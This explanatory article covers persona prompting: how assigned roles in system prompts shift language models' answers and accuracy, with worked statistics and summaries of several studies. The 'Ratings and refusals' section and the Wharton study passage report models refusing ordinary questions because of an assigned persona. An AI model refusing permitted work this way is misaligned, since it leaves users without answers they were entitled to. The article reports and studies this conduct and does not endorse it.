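# Persona prompting: how assigned roles and mixed personas affect language models on labelled tasks

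## What is a persona prompt, and what counts as a change in behaviour?

A persona prompt is text in a language model's instructions that assigns the model a role, an identity or a set of traits before it starts a task. It is usually one sentence, called the persona description, such as "You are a sports reporter", "You are a lawyer" or "You are a helpful assistant". Some people use persona prompts to get a certain tone. Others hope that a model given the role of chemist will make fewer mistakes in chemistry. Researchers also use roles to simulate the opinions of groups they would otherwise have to survey.

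A large language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a great deal of text and uses them to continue whatever text it receives, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Google's *Prompt design strategies* gives the example of "The dog jumped over the", for which the model gives "fence" a probability of 0.77, "ledge" 0.12 and "blanket" 0.03. The same text always produces the same probabilities, and any randomness comes from how the program then picks a token. It can always take the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding, or it can draw at random, with a setting called temperature controlling how random the draw is.

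In most applications, the prompt has two parts: a system prompt, which holds standing instructions from whoever built the application, and a user prompt, which holds the request. OpenAI now calls the builder's instructions the "developer message" and ranks them above the user's. It compares the two to a function and its arguments. The role normally goes in the system prompt. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) tested 162 personas on seven models. They put "You are a" plus the persona in the system message, or at the top of the prompt for models that had no system message.

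### What developers recommend

Wharton's research summary *Stop Telling AI Who to Be* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all included persona prompting in their official guidance. OpenAI's general guide divides a developer message into four parts, usually starting with "Identity", and its sample prompt for labelling product reviews opens with a role line. OpenAI's *Prompting* advises developers to keep role guidance in the system message and task details in the user message, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* suggests starting complex prompts with a "Role" line of one or two sentences. Google lists the persona as optional, though its sample template begins "You are a" followed by a blank. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that a role focuses Claude's behaviour and tone, and that even one sentence makes a difference.

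Developers' guides now promise less from role prompts than they used to. In an earlier guide, Anthropic called role prompting the most powerful way to use system prompts and listed "enhanced accuracy" among its benefits, with legal analysis and financial modelling as examples. Its current advice on roles mentions only behaviour and tone. The newest OpenAI guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, offers sample prompts for writing style, task completion and coding, but doesn't suggest a role line. Google warns that its Gemini 3 models take an assigned persona seriously and will sometimes ignore instructions in order to maintain it. These guides show what developers recommend, but not how many people follow the advice or whether they get better answers when they do.

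### One headline, with and without a role

AG News is a collection of news articles, each labelled with one of four topics: world, sports, business or technology. *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation* (Bui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses it as a test case. Suppose a user prompt asks a model to choose one of those topics for the headline "City approves $900 million bond for new ballpark". (The headline and the probabilities are invented.) With no role, the model gives "business" a probability of 0.55 and "sports" 0.40. When the developer adds "You are a sports reporter, specializing in baseball" to the system prompt, "business" falls to 0.36 and "sports" rises to 0.60. Under greedy decoding, the label changes from "business" to "sports". For a headline about a cup final, the same role might move "sports" from 0.98 to 0.99, a change that would not show in the label.

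In symbols, let $x$ be the input, $y$ the output and $g$ the persona description. Without a role the model assigns each possible output the probability $p(y \mid x)$, where the bar means "given". With a role this becomes

$$p(y \mid g, x).$$

Bui and colleagues use this notation, and define the second quantity as the probability the model gives to $y$ when its prompt is $g$ followed by $x$. The role is therefore just extra text in the prompt, and like any extra text it can shift the probabilities for reasons that have little to do with its meaning.

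Where the output is longer than one token, the model computes its probability step by step:

$$p(y \mid g, x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid g, x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything the model has already written. The role sits in the condition at every step. A one-word label therefore gives it a single opportunity to change something, while a news article gives it hundreds, and an early change carries forward into the text that follows.

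### Three claims that people run together

When someone reports that a role "works", they may only mean that it changes the output, so that $p(y \mid g, x)$ differs from $p(y \mid x)$ for at least some inputs. Comparing outputs with and without the role is enough to check this, provided the difference is larger than the model's ordinary randomness.

They may instead mean that the output becomes more correct. Checking that also requires an answer key and a count of right answers with and without the role.

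Or they may mean that the output changes in the way the described person would answer. If $q_g(y \mid x)$ is the share of real baseball reporters who would give answer $y$ to input $x$, the claim is that $p(y \mid g, x)$ is closer to $q_g(y \mid x)$ than $p(y \mid x)$ is. Testing this requires collecting answers from baseball reporters, because an answer key doesn't show how they would respond.

In the ballpark example, the role changed the model's label from "business" to "sports". If the dataset labels the article "business", the role also introduced an error. Neither fact shows which label a baseball reporter would choose. Reporters who have covered stadium finance might well choose "business", in which case the role made the model follow a stereotype of the job that those reporters don't fit.

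A model can also become less accurate as it comes to resemble its assigned role more closely. A model that plays a toddler convincingly should fail a chemistry exam, so a drop in accuracy on that exam would count as evidence of resemblance. The relationship is less obvious for expert roles. A higher score under "You are a physician" would show that the model got more questions right, but physicians also make characteristic mistakes, and a model could improve its score without sharing any of them.

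How well these claims can be tested depends on the task. On a known-answer task, people accept one answer as correct. An example is MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, whose test set has about 14,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects. On a contested-label task, such as rating how offensive a post is, careful people disagree. Luz de Araujo and Roth make a similar distinction between "objective" tasks, which have a ground truth, and "subjective" tasks, which have none. A dataset of offensive posts may still give each post a single label, often by majority vote, but a model's score against those labels measures agreement with the majority. For contested labels, it is more informative to compare the model's answers with those of the particular people the role describes. Even a known-answer dataset like AG News can contain contestable items like the ballpark headline.

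### What to compare with, and in what units

Any claim that a role changed a model's behaviour needs a comparison. The simplest is the no-persona baseline, which uses the same model and task but leaves out the role text. This is a weak control on its own, because the two prompts differ in wording and length as well as in the role.

Luz de Araujo and Roth used "helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it written by GPT-4, such as "fruitful facilitator", as control personas. All 30 mean roughly the same thing, so differences in the model's answers across them show how sensitive it is to wording alone. A role has an effect of its own only to the extent that it changes the answers more than these rewordings do. In their study, answers varied more across roles than across the controls. The controls will overstate the effect of wording if any of the paraphrases suggests a different character.

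On tasks with known answers, the basic measure is accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly. Researchers report differences in accuracy in percentage points, so a fall from 80% to 78% is a fall of 2 percentage points, although it is 2.5% of the original figure.

Accuracy can hide a lopsided classifier, so many studies of labelling report F1 as well. For one label, say "sports", precision is the share of the items the model called sports that really are sports, and recall is the share of the real sports items that it found. F1 combines the two:

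$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

If a model labels 100 articles as sports, 80 of them correctly, and the collection contains 120 sports articles, then precision is 0.80, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.73. With several labels, researchers often compute F1 for each and average the scores. F1 suits persona experiments because a sports reporter role might make the model label more articles as sports, whether or not they are, which would raise recall for that label and lower its precision.

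Free text, such as a generated review, has no label to count, so researchers use text embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate program, called a sentence encoder, computes from a passage so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two embeddings roughly measures how much a role has changed the text, but not whether the change is an improvement.

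### Why a small change in accuracy can hide a large change in answers

Consider an invented test of 1,000 questions. With no role the model answers 800 correctly. With a role it answers 780 correctly, and accuracy has fallen by 2 percentage points, which looks like very little. Now line up the two sets of answers question by question:

| | Right with the role | Wrong with the role |
|---|---|---|
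| Right without the role | 740 | 60 |
| Wrong without the role | 40 | 160 |

Adding the role corrected 40 answers and spoiled 60, a net loss of 20 correct answers. At least 100 answers therefore changed, five times the net loss. The total could be higher, because the model may have swapped one wrong option for another on some of the 160 questions it got wrong both times.

Is the loss of 20 more than bad luck? The usual tool is McNemar's test, which psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947 for paired yes-or-no results. It uses only the questions on which the two conditions disagree. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), which compares scoring methods on the same test items, gives the reason: items on which both measurements agree carry no information about a difference between them. Let $b$ be the number of spoiled answers and $c$ the number of corrected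 ones. Then

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(60-40)^2}{60+40} = 4.0.$$

If the role were as likely to spoil a correct answer as to fix a wrong one, the probability of a statistic at least this large would be about 0.046, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05.

The result only just passes the 0.05 threshold, though. The Ukrainian study uses a continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the difference between $b$ and $c$ before squaring it. This lowers the statistic to 3.61 and raises the probability to 0.057. An exact calculation also gives 0.057, which is the probability that 100 fair coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 60 to 40. The result is weak evidence either way, because whether it passes the threshold depends on the formula used.

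Pairing still matters a good deal. An analyst who ignored it, and treated 800 and 780 out of 1,000 as scores from two unrelated sets of questions, would get a probability of about 0.27 and see nothing of interest. The same 2-point fall can also rest on very different evidence, depending on how many answers changed:

| Corrected | Spoiled | Change in accuracy | Statistic | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
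| 0 | 20 | −2 points | 20.0 | below 0.00001 |
| 40 | 60 | −2 points | 4.0 | 0.046 |
| 140 | 160 | −2 points | 1.3 | 0.25 |

McNemar's test measures whether a role makes answers more or less correct overall. It shouldn't be used to decide whether the role changes answers at all, because the statistic is zero if a role corrects 50 answers and spoils 50 others. Testing many roles can also produce false positives. Among 162 roles with no real effect, about eight would pass the 0.05 threshold by chance. Luz de Araujo and Roth handled this with Cochran's Q test, which extends McNemar's to many conditions. Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, ran the exact version of McNemar's test and corrected for the number of comparisons.

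This cancelling out also happens in real models, even when the added text is meaningless. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of benchmark questions and asked each question repeatedly with and without them. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell by 2.1 points, almost exactly the figure in the invented example. They also measured what they call instability, the average size of the change in the model's success rate on each question, whether up or down, which would be 10 points in the invented example. For GPT-5.4 it was 4.6 points, after they subtracted an estimate of the noise from sampling alone. On the worst-affected tenth of questions, the success rate fell by 26.2 points.

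These figures do not apply directly to roles, because a persona description is far shorter than 10,000 tokens and instability tended to grow with the length of the added text. They still mean that if adding "You are a sports reporter" changed a hundred answers, that alone would not show that the model had responded to the idea of a sports reporter. Zhang and colleagues also found that which questions got easier or harder was almost uncorrelated between models, so the answers that changed in one model do little to predict which will change in another.

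## Do assigned roles change a model's answers, and do expert roles make them more accurate?

Assigned roles change a model's answers more than rewording the prompt does. Expert roles have mostly not made those answers more accurate, though a few studies report large gains.

### 162 personas and 30 helpful assistants

In their 2024 experiment, Luz de Araujo and Roth tested seven models with 162 personas, ranging from "lawyer" and "gay person" to Fidel Castro. Each model worked through five datasets. Three have answer keys: MMLU, TruthfulQA (817 questions that invite popular misconceptions) and BBQ, which asks about people from different social groups. Half of BBQ's questions give too little information to answer, so the correct answer is "unknown". The other two datasets are a set of attitude questionnaires and 626 tweets that the models rated for offensiveness and racism.

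On TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5 scored 38.56 percentage points higher as an "asexual person" than as a "person with fascism ideology", a difference of about 315 questions. These were its best and worst personas on that dataset out of 162, and neither is an expert role. Averaged over the three datasets with answer keys, the gap between the best and worst personas was 20.77 points for GPT-3.5 and 4.58 for GPT-4, the smallest gap among the seven models.

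Gaps of this kind also grow with the number of prompts. If roles and controls came from the same bell curve, the range among 162 roles would be about 30% wider than among 30 controls. That difference is too small to explain the results, because the control personas clustered around the no-persona baseline while the roles spread well beyond it.

Some of the variation in scores was also related to the role's meaning. Averaged across models, MMLU scores rose with the persona's level of education, and "person of atheism belief" was among the ten best personas on TruthfulQA for all seven models. Zhang and colleagues found no such pattern across models when they used meaningless text.

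To test expertise, Luz de Araujo and Roth matched personas to four groups of MMLU subjects: two legal roles for law, three technical roles for computer science, a psychologist for psychology and eleven medical roles for health. They ranked all 193 prompts, including the 30 controls and the one with no role, by accuracy, averaged over models, on the narrow subject and on the whole exam. Rank 1 is best:

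| Subject | No role, on the subject | Best expert, on the subject | Average expert, on the subject | Average expert, on all of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 2 | 1 | 4 | 75 |
| Computer science | 22 | 5 | 22.7 | 60.3 |
| Psychology | 3 | 1 | 1 | 56 |
| Health | 1 | 4 | 58.6 | 90.6 |

On MMLU as a whole, the prompt with no role ranked first out of 193. In three of the four subjects, at least one role with expertise in that subject ranked above it. But picking the best of several roles after seeing the scores overstates how well expert roles do, and the average expert role ranked above the no-role prompt only in psychology, which had just one expert role. Ranks also don't show how large the differences are, so the gap between first and fourth place could be a fraction of a point. On these figures, a developer who tells a general-purpose assistant to act as a lawyer might gain a little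 accuracy on legal questions and would probably lose some on everything else.

On BBQ, a role could reduce bias and accuracy together. All eighteen personas from groups that appear in the benchmark's questions ranked better for bias and worse for accuracy on questions about their own group than they did overall. In the ambiguous stories, a model tended to pick the person who shared its persona's identity when it should have answered "unknown". These wrong answers lowered accuracy, but they improved the bias score because the model gave them more often when they went against a stereotype.

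### Ratings and refusals

Roles also changed how every model rated the tweets. In the role of a comedian, GPT-3.5 rated them as much less offensive and less racist than it did in any other role. Its ratings also differed between the control prompts. In the various "helpful assistant" roles, it rated the tweets as more racist than it did with no role, and its ratings agreed less with those of human annotators. The estimated effect of the comedian role would therefore depend on whether a study compared it with an empty prompt or with "helpful assistant".

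The tweets came with ratings from 184 people who had also filled in the attitude questionnaires, so Luz de Araujo and Roth could check whether attitudes were related to ratings in the same way for personas as for people. In six of the seven models, the personas matched the human pattern better than chance. Among the human annotators, those with more racist beliefs gave lower offensiveness ratings to tweets that targeted Black people and higher ones to tweets written in African-American English, but most models' personas didn't distinguish between the two kinds of tweet.

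Refusal rates varied erratically between personas. On the attitude questionnaires, GPT-4 refused 22.82% of the time as Rosa Luxemburg and 97.85% of the time as the Austrian politician Jörg Haider, although the reason it gave, that it couldn't respond as a real person, applied equally to both. Google's Gemma-7b refused 28.73% of prompts as "black person" and 3.00% as "african-american person". On an exam, a refusal can look just like a wrong answer. "Person with fascism ideology" had the highest average refusal rate of the ideology personas, so refusals may account for some of its poor results on TruthfulQA.

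### The early dispute over role-play prompting

By then, researchers disagreed about expert roles. *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (Kong, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested them with GPT-3.5 on 12 sets of reasoning problems. The model scored higher with a role than with the question alone on ten sets, and about the same on the other two, where it already scored above 97%. Accuracy rose from 53.5% to 63.8% on AQuA, a set of algebra problems with five options each, and from 23.8% to 84.2% on a puzzle that involves joining the last letters of several words.

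The role may have helped on the letter puzzle by getting GPT-3.5 to write out intermediate steps before answering, which has little to do with expertise. This is called chain-of-thought reasoning, and it helps on problems of this kind. Given the names "Williams Reza Ashton Lillian" and no role, the model immediately wrote "saznln". In the role of a teacher, it went through the names one at a time and correctly answered "sann". Kong and colleagues concluded that the role triggered chain-of-thought reasoning indirectly. Triggering it directly, by adding "Let's think step by step" to the question, raised the letter score to only 53.2%. But this did better than the role at tracking coin flips (98.8% against 89.4%) and at tracking who holds which object after several swaps (73.5% against 67.7%).

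Some of the role texts also told the model how to do the task. For the swapping puzzle, GPT-3.5 played a "recorder" who would record the whole process before announcing the result. That is an instruction to work step by step, which would probably help even without the role.

The usual prompt was also much more elaborate than "You are a math teacher". It had two rounds: the user assigned the role and described it in flattering terms, the model accepted, and only then came the question. The researchers sampled several acceptances, picked the one that seemed most immersed in the role and reused it for every question. They built up this prompt in stages on AQuA:

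| Prompt | AQuA accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question only | 53.5% |
| One line making the model a math teacher | 57.1% |
| An "excellent" teacher who is always correct, with the user as a student | 60.2% |
| The same, with the model's acceptance added | 61.4% |
| The same, with one more sentence about exploring the wonders of mathematics | 63.8% |

AQuA's test set has 254 questions, so the one-line role gained 9 correct answers and the full dialogue gained 26. By McNemar's test, a net gain of 26 is significant at the 0.05 level unless more than 176 answers switched between right and wrong, which would be most of the test set. A net gain of 9 is significant only if no more than 21 answers switched. The cheerful last sentence, which contains no mathematics, added 6 correct answers, two-thirds as many as the one-line role. Because Kong and colleagues compared these designs on AQuA, the winning design's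 score there is probably somewhat too high.

They also changed the role while keeping the two-round format. As a police officer or a farmer, GPT-3.5 still scored 59.8% on AQuA, a gain of about 6 points, compared with 10 as a math teacher. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require a role with any competence in algebra. Roles that implied incompetence lowered the score, to 51.6% for a "careless student" and 45.3% for a "math rookie".

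Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024) reported the opposing result in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. They also used 162 roles, but a different set, made up of 112 occupations and 50 relationships, such as mother, friend and boss. They put 2,410 MMLU questions in 26 subjects to nine open-weight models from four families. One template stated the role ("You are a lawyer"), another stated the audience ("You are talking to a lawyer"), and each had a variant with the word "Imagine".

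None of the 162 roles made answers significantly more accurate than asking the question alone. Most made no significant difference, and some lowered accuracy, especially in Llama 3 70B. The 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 were insensitive to all the roles. Telling the model whom it was talking to worked slightly better than assigning it a role.

Zheng and colleagues found that a role from the right field did better than a role from the wrong field by 0.004, or 0.4 of a percentage point. With 162 roles and four templates, each model had to produce about 1.6 million answers. A sample that large can make an effect statistically significant even when it is too small to notice in use.

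Differences in prompts and tasks explain much of the disagreement, since both teams used the question alone as their baseline. Zheng and colleagues put one plain sentence in front of exam questions, many of which test recall. Kong and colleagues wrote a dialogue for each type of problem and used it on puzzles where writing out the steps makes a large difference. Their closest equivalent to the plain sentence is the one-line math teacher prompt, whose 9 extra correct answers are weak evidence that it helped. The results are compatible if a one-sentence role does very little on its own but an elaborate role-play can get an older model to work more carefully.

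In the Zheng study, picking the best of the 162 roles separately for each question would raise accuracy substantially, but this requires knowing the answers. Chance also inflates the gain. If a model had an independent 5% chance of answering a hard question correctly under each role, the chance that at least one of the 162 roles got it right would be $1 - 0.95^{162}$, or 99.98%, even though no role is better than any other. Real answers aren't independent, so the inflation is smaller in practice. Zheng and colleagues trained classifiers to choose roles in advance, and most of their selection methods did little better than picking at random.

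Later findings are mixed. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found that expert personas lowered MMLU scores. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that expert roles often helped or made no difference, and occasionally did harm.

### A 44-point gain

The largest recent claim for expert roles comes from *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). Its prompt tells the model that it is an expert in some role and should use that expertise to think step by step. Across 20 models and seven benchmarks, the prompt beat the better of two baselines in about two-thirds of cases. The baselines were the question alone and the question with "Let's think step by step". The biggest gain was on AQuA, where Google's Gemma 3 12B went from 23.2%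 with the step-by-step phrase to 67.3% with the role.

That starting score is suspiciously low. AQuA has five options, so blind guessing scores about 20%, and the same model solved over 85% of the grade-school problems in another arithmetic test without any role. It seems unlikely that it could do almost no algebra without an expert role. Khan and colleagues extracted each answer with a program that searched for text in an acceptable format, such as a capital letter from A to E, so a model could lose points for correct answers that it laid out differently. The problem is even clearer in one of their side experiments, where Gemma 2 9B scored 3.94% on AQuA in the role of a poet. That is about a fifth of the score expected from guessing, so the program must have failed to find a valid answer, or found the wrong letter, in most of the responses. Much of the 44-point gain may therefore come from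 a change in layout.

The reported scores also have a selection problem, because Khan and colleagues show only the best combination of role and prompt position for each model and benchmark. Most of the open-weight models had six combinations (two roles in three positions), and some OpenAI models had up to 24 (eight roles in three positions). If rewording alone moves accuracy with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of six equally good versions will on average score about 2.5 points above a typical one, and the best of 24 about 3.9 points above. Some of the gains are smaller than this, such as GPT-4.1-mini's rise from 85.04% to 86.22% on AQuA. Others are too big to dismiss in this way, including GPT-4o-mini's rise from 69.29% to 78.74%. Khan and colleagues ran no significance tests, and they advise readers to treat small gains on small datasets with caution.

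Some scores also fell sharply. On OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science and common sense, Gemma 3 12B scored 85.39% with the bare question and 51.40% with the best of the preset roles. It scored only 32.80% with the step-by-step phrase alone, so it isn't clear that the role caused the drop. When the researchers removed the step-by-step wording and kept the role on six models, scores on the trivia benchmark rose for all six, by 0.8 to 4.5 points, but scores on OpenBookQA fell for four.

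Khan and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. If roles help mainly by triggering step-by-step reasoning, they should help less when a model already reasons this way unprompted.

### Experts, children and toddlers on harder exams

Basil, Shapiro and colleagues at Wharton tested two such models, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, in December 2025 (*Playing Pretend*), along with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model answered 300 MMLU-Pro questions on engineering, law and chemistry, and the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems on which people with PhDs in the relevant field score about 65%. The researchers asked every question 25 times under each prompt.

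The expert prompts cast the model as a "world-class expert" in one of eight fields, from physics to history. Other prompts cast it as a layperson, a young child who sometimes mixes things up, or a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese. These roles were all added to the same system prompt, "You are a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly." The baseline used that prompt too, so the experiment measures the effect of adding a role to a model that already had a flattering persona.

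On GPQA, no expert role reliably beat the baseline in any model. Matching the expert's field to the question didn't help either. For example, a physics expert was no better than the baseline on physics questions. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models had no significant gain from any expert role, and there were nine significant losses. The sixth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had modest gains from five expert roles. It scored 8.9 points above its baseline as an engineering expert.

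Roles that implied ignorance had a clearer effect. All three lowered o4-mini's score on GPQA, and the toddler role reduced accuracy in four of the six models, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. But Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 9.8 points higher on GPQA in the young child role. Basil and colleagues attribute this to a quirk of the model. It could also be chance, since they made dozens of comparisons.

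Expert roles from the wrong field caused a different kind of failure, refusal to answer. When told it was an expert in an unrelated subject, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused an average of 10.56 times out of 25, usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise. Refusing was a reasonable way to follow the role, but a user who wanted an answer would have been better off without the role.

The 25 repetitions give a good estimate of how often a model gets each question right, but having only a few hundred questions still limits how precisely the experiment can measure a role's average effect. Suppose a role raises the success rate on some questions and lowers it on others, with a standard deviation of 30 points. The average change over 198 questions then has a margin of error of about 4 points, however many times each question is repeated. The published intervals are wider. The 95% interval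 for the young child role's 9.8-point gain, meaning the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 2.9 to 16.4 points. The Wharton experiment would probably have detected a 10-point benefit from expert roles, but could easily have missed a 2-point benefit.

Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that people expected personas to help a great deal when language models first came out, but that "it matters less today". He still considers them very useful for shaping tone. A fading effect on accuracy would fit the chain-of-thought explanation, but none of these studies ran the same role prompts on a series of older and newer models to check.

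### Whole professional profiles

A one-sentence role contains no knowledge, so a more detailed role might work better. *Scientific Agents* (Kassis, 2026) tested this with a public collection of 503 professional profiles, which have a median length of about 2,500 words. Each opens with a line such as "You are an experienced bioinformatician" and then describes the field's methods, tools, common errors and reporting standards. Kassis works for K-Dense, the company that made the profiles, but the results are unfavourable to the profiles.

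Gemini 3.8 Flash answered each question under five system prompts: "You are a helpful assistant", the opening sentence of the matching profile, the whole matching profile, a whole profile from an unrelated field, and a general guide to scientific rigour, about as long as a typical profile. Comparing these prompts can separate the effect of the title from the effects of the professional advice and the prompt's length. The questions came from nine text-based science tasks, and 4,488 of them had valid answers under all five prompts. A program graded the answers by fixed rules.

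Averaged over the nine tasks, the full profile scored 0.6 points lower than the helpful assistant, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to +0.2. Kassis also compared the profile with the other three prompts, and subtraction gives each one's position relative to the helpful assistant:

| System prompt | Average accuracy compared with "You are a helpful assistant" |
|---|---|
| Opening sentence of the matching profile | −0.1 points |
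| General guide to scientific rigour | +0.3 points |
| Full profile from an unrelated field | −0.3 points |
| Full matching profile | −0.6 points |

These differences are tiny, and they give no sign that the right profession works better than the wrong one. The interval for the matching profile ends at +0.2, so an average benefit of even 1 point looks unlikely for this model on these tasks. The Wharton study could set only a much looser limit. Results varied more on individual tasks. The profiles' largest drop was 2.2 points, on a set of medical questions. On a chemistry test, the model scored above 90% under every prompt, which left little room for improvement.

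The full profile also made the model write 1.5–2.3 times as much, counting its reasoning, and raised the cost of a successful answer to 2.2–4.5 times the baseline. Using only the single opening sentence cost about the same as using the helpful assistant prompt.

Kassis then tested the model on more practical work, 60 bioinformatics problems, each with real data files and tools for analysing them. The model attempted each problem three times with the bioinformatician profile and three times with the plain prompt. It solved 46.7% with the profile and 56.7% without, a loss of 10 points (interval 3.3 to 16.7). The differences in the three rounds were −11.7, −18.3 and 0 points.

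Running out of budget explains much of this. An attempt ended after 35 minutes or 600,000 tokens, and the program sent the system prompt again at every step. A profile of the collection's median length, about 4,800 tokens, would use 193,000 tokens over forty steps, nearly a third of the allowance. With the profile, 88 of 180 attempts hit a limit, compared with 61 of 180 without it. In the first round, the attempts that finished in time succeeded at almost the same rate, 87.9% with the profile and 87.8% without. That comparison is only suggestive, because the prompt affects which attempts finish, and those may be on easier problems. The loss matters under a fixed budget, but it gives little reason to think the profile made the model worse at biology.

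In the same experiment, failed requests could have made the expert profile seem much more helpful than it was. During the first pass through one large benchmark, 27.9% of requests with the short helpful-assistant prompt failed because of errors at the company providing access to the model, compared with only 1.2% of requests with the profile. If failed requests were scored as wrong answers, the profile would have appeared to raise accuracy from 54.0% to 71.6%. The general guide and the unrelated profiles did just as well, so professional knowledge did not cause the difference, though it is unclear what did. After Kassis retried the failed requests, the profile's advantage on that benchmark shrank to 0.8 points.

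### Advice, plans and documents

Multiple-choice exams are a poor test of some of what people want from an expert role. Anthropic's older guide illustrated the benefit of a role with a contract review, a kind of work that science exams don't test. In that example, Claude might overlook critical problems without a role and catch them with one.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, came closer to it. They collected real conversations in which a user had assigned a role and asked for something substantial, such as a clinical guideline from a cardiologist. They then made two versions of each request, one with the role and one without, and added the same checkable constraints to both, for example a word count, a forbidden word or a fixed closing phrase. A program checked whether each response met its constraints. Another language model,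 the largest Qwen3.5, graded the content against a checklist written from the version without the role. The eight models included several from 2026:

| Model | Met the constraints | Expert depth | Correctness in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −20.1 | +7.7 | +4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −17.0 | −0.2 | −4.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −29.3 | +10.5 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | −28.9 | +19.3 | +9.1 |
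| Llama 3.3 70B | −30.1 | +1.0 | +0.5 |

The figures are changes in percentage points when the role is present. For the two content scores, one point is 1% of the scale's full length. "Expert depth" includes setting priorities and noticing trade-offs and unusual cases. In one example, adding "as a data scientist" to a request about predicting sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries changed the answer from a generic set of steps to a plan that dealt with the shortage of positive cases and warned that aggressive fluids can be dangerous after a brain injury.

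The gain in depth remained when Ji and colleagues adjusted for response length and when judges from the Gemini, GPT and Claude families re-scored 200 pairs, but its size is less certain. A Qwen judge gave all four Qwen models gains of 18 to 20 points, while the other four gained 10.5 at most and Claude gained nothing. Correctness in the field is the closest of the three measures to accuracy, but it is also the least reliable, because the role raised or lowered it depending on the judge. So a role can make an answer read more like an expert's, but we can't tell from this experiment whether the answer is more often right.

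In most models, roles also led to slightly more unsupported specifics, such as invented statistics and institutions. This seems to come from the extra elaboration that roles encourage, since the effect disappeared after the adjustment for length.

Instruction-following fell surprisingly far for the addition of a few words. The fall doesn't depend on a judge's taste, and length doesn't explain it. It was largest for constraints on the response's content and smaller for constraints on its format. Kassis's science questions constrained only the format, requiring a final line with the answer in a set form, which may be why a one-sentence role did so little harm there.

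## Do models ignore the details of a role that should not matter?

Models often don't ignore these details. People who write roles tend to include details that are irrelevant to the task, such as a name, and these can change how many questions a model gets right. *Principled Personas*, the broadest test, found that a name or a favourite colour could significantly change accuracy on up to 59% of tasks. For demographic roles such as "a religious person", researchers found very large losses in accuracy in 2023, but newer models show effects that are smaller or vary in direction.

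### Three requirements for a role

The team behind *Principled Personas* began by reviewing 21 papers that had used roles to improve performance. Fifteen tested only OpenAI models, and some had no no-persona baseline. Some also gave their models names without checking whether the names made a difference. The team then set out what a role ought to do:

- An expert in the field of the task should do at least as well as the model with no role.
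- Irrelevant details, such as names and favourite colours, should make no difference.
- Education, field and specialization should put performance in the expected order, so that a college graduate does better than someone who left after primary school.

They tested nine open-weight models, three sizes from each of three families. Size means the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Google's Gemma 2 models had 2, 9 and 27 billion, Meta's Llama 3 models had 3, 8 and 70 billion, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models had 3, 7 and 72 billion. The 27 tasks contained 21,575 questions, all with answer keys. The tasks covered fourteen MMLU-Pro subjects, seven branches of competition mathematics, four reasoning tasks, grade-school arithmetic and TruthfulQA.

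Each role had a single attribute, such as one of twelve names ("Your name is Fatima"), six colours ("Your favorite color is green") or six levels of education. The researchers wrote some of the expert roles by hand, one for each task. Gemma 2 27B wrote the others for each question, at three degrees of specialization, for example history, ancient history and Minoan civilization.

### How the metrics work

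Let $M(p, T)$ be a model's accuracy on task $T$ with persona $p$, and $M(\varnothing, T)$ its accuracy with no persona. The Expertise Advantage of an expert persona is the difference:

$$\mathrm{Adv}(p, T) = M(p, T) - M(\varnothing, T).$$

It should be zero or higher. For irrelevant details, the researchers calculated the same difference for every persona in a set $I_T$, such as the twelve names, and kept only the lowest value:

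$$\mathrm{Rob}(I_T, T) = \min_{p \in I_T} \mathrm{Adv}(p, T).$$

They call this Robustness, and it should be zero. Suppose a model scores 70% on some task with no persona, and scores as follows with each colour (the figures are invented):

| Favourite colour | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 70.5% | +0.5 |
| Blue | 69% | −1 |
| Green | 71% | +1 |
| Yellow | 70% | 0 |
| Black | 66% | −4 |
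| White | 69.5% | −0.5 |

Robustness is −4 points, although the average change is only −0.7. A Robustness of zero wouldn't prove that colours don't matter, because the minimum would also be zero if yellow had no effect and the other five colours each added 5 points.

The last metric, Fidelity, is Kendall's rank correlation between the expected order of the personas and the order of their scores. It compares the personas two at a time. With $n$ personas there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and if $C$ of them are in the expected order and $D$ are reversed,

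$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

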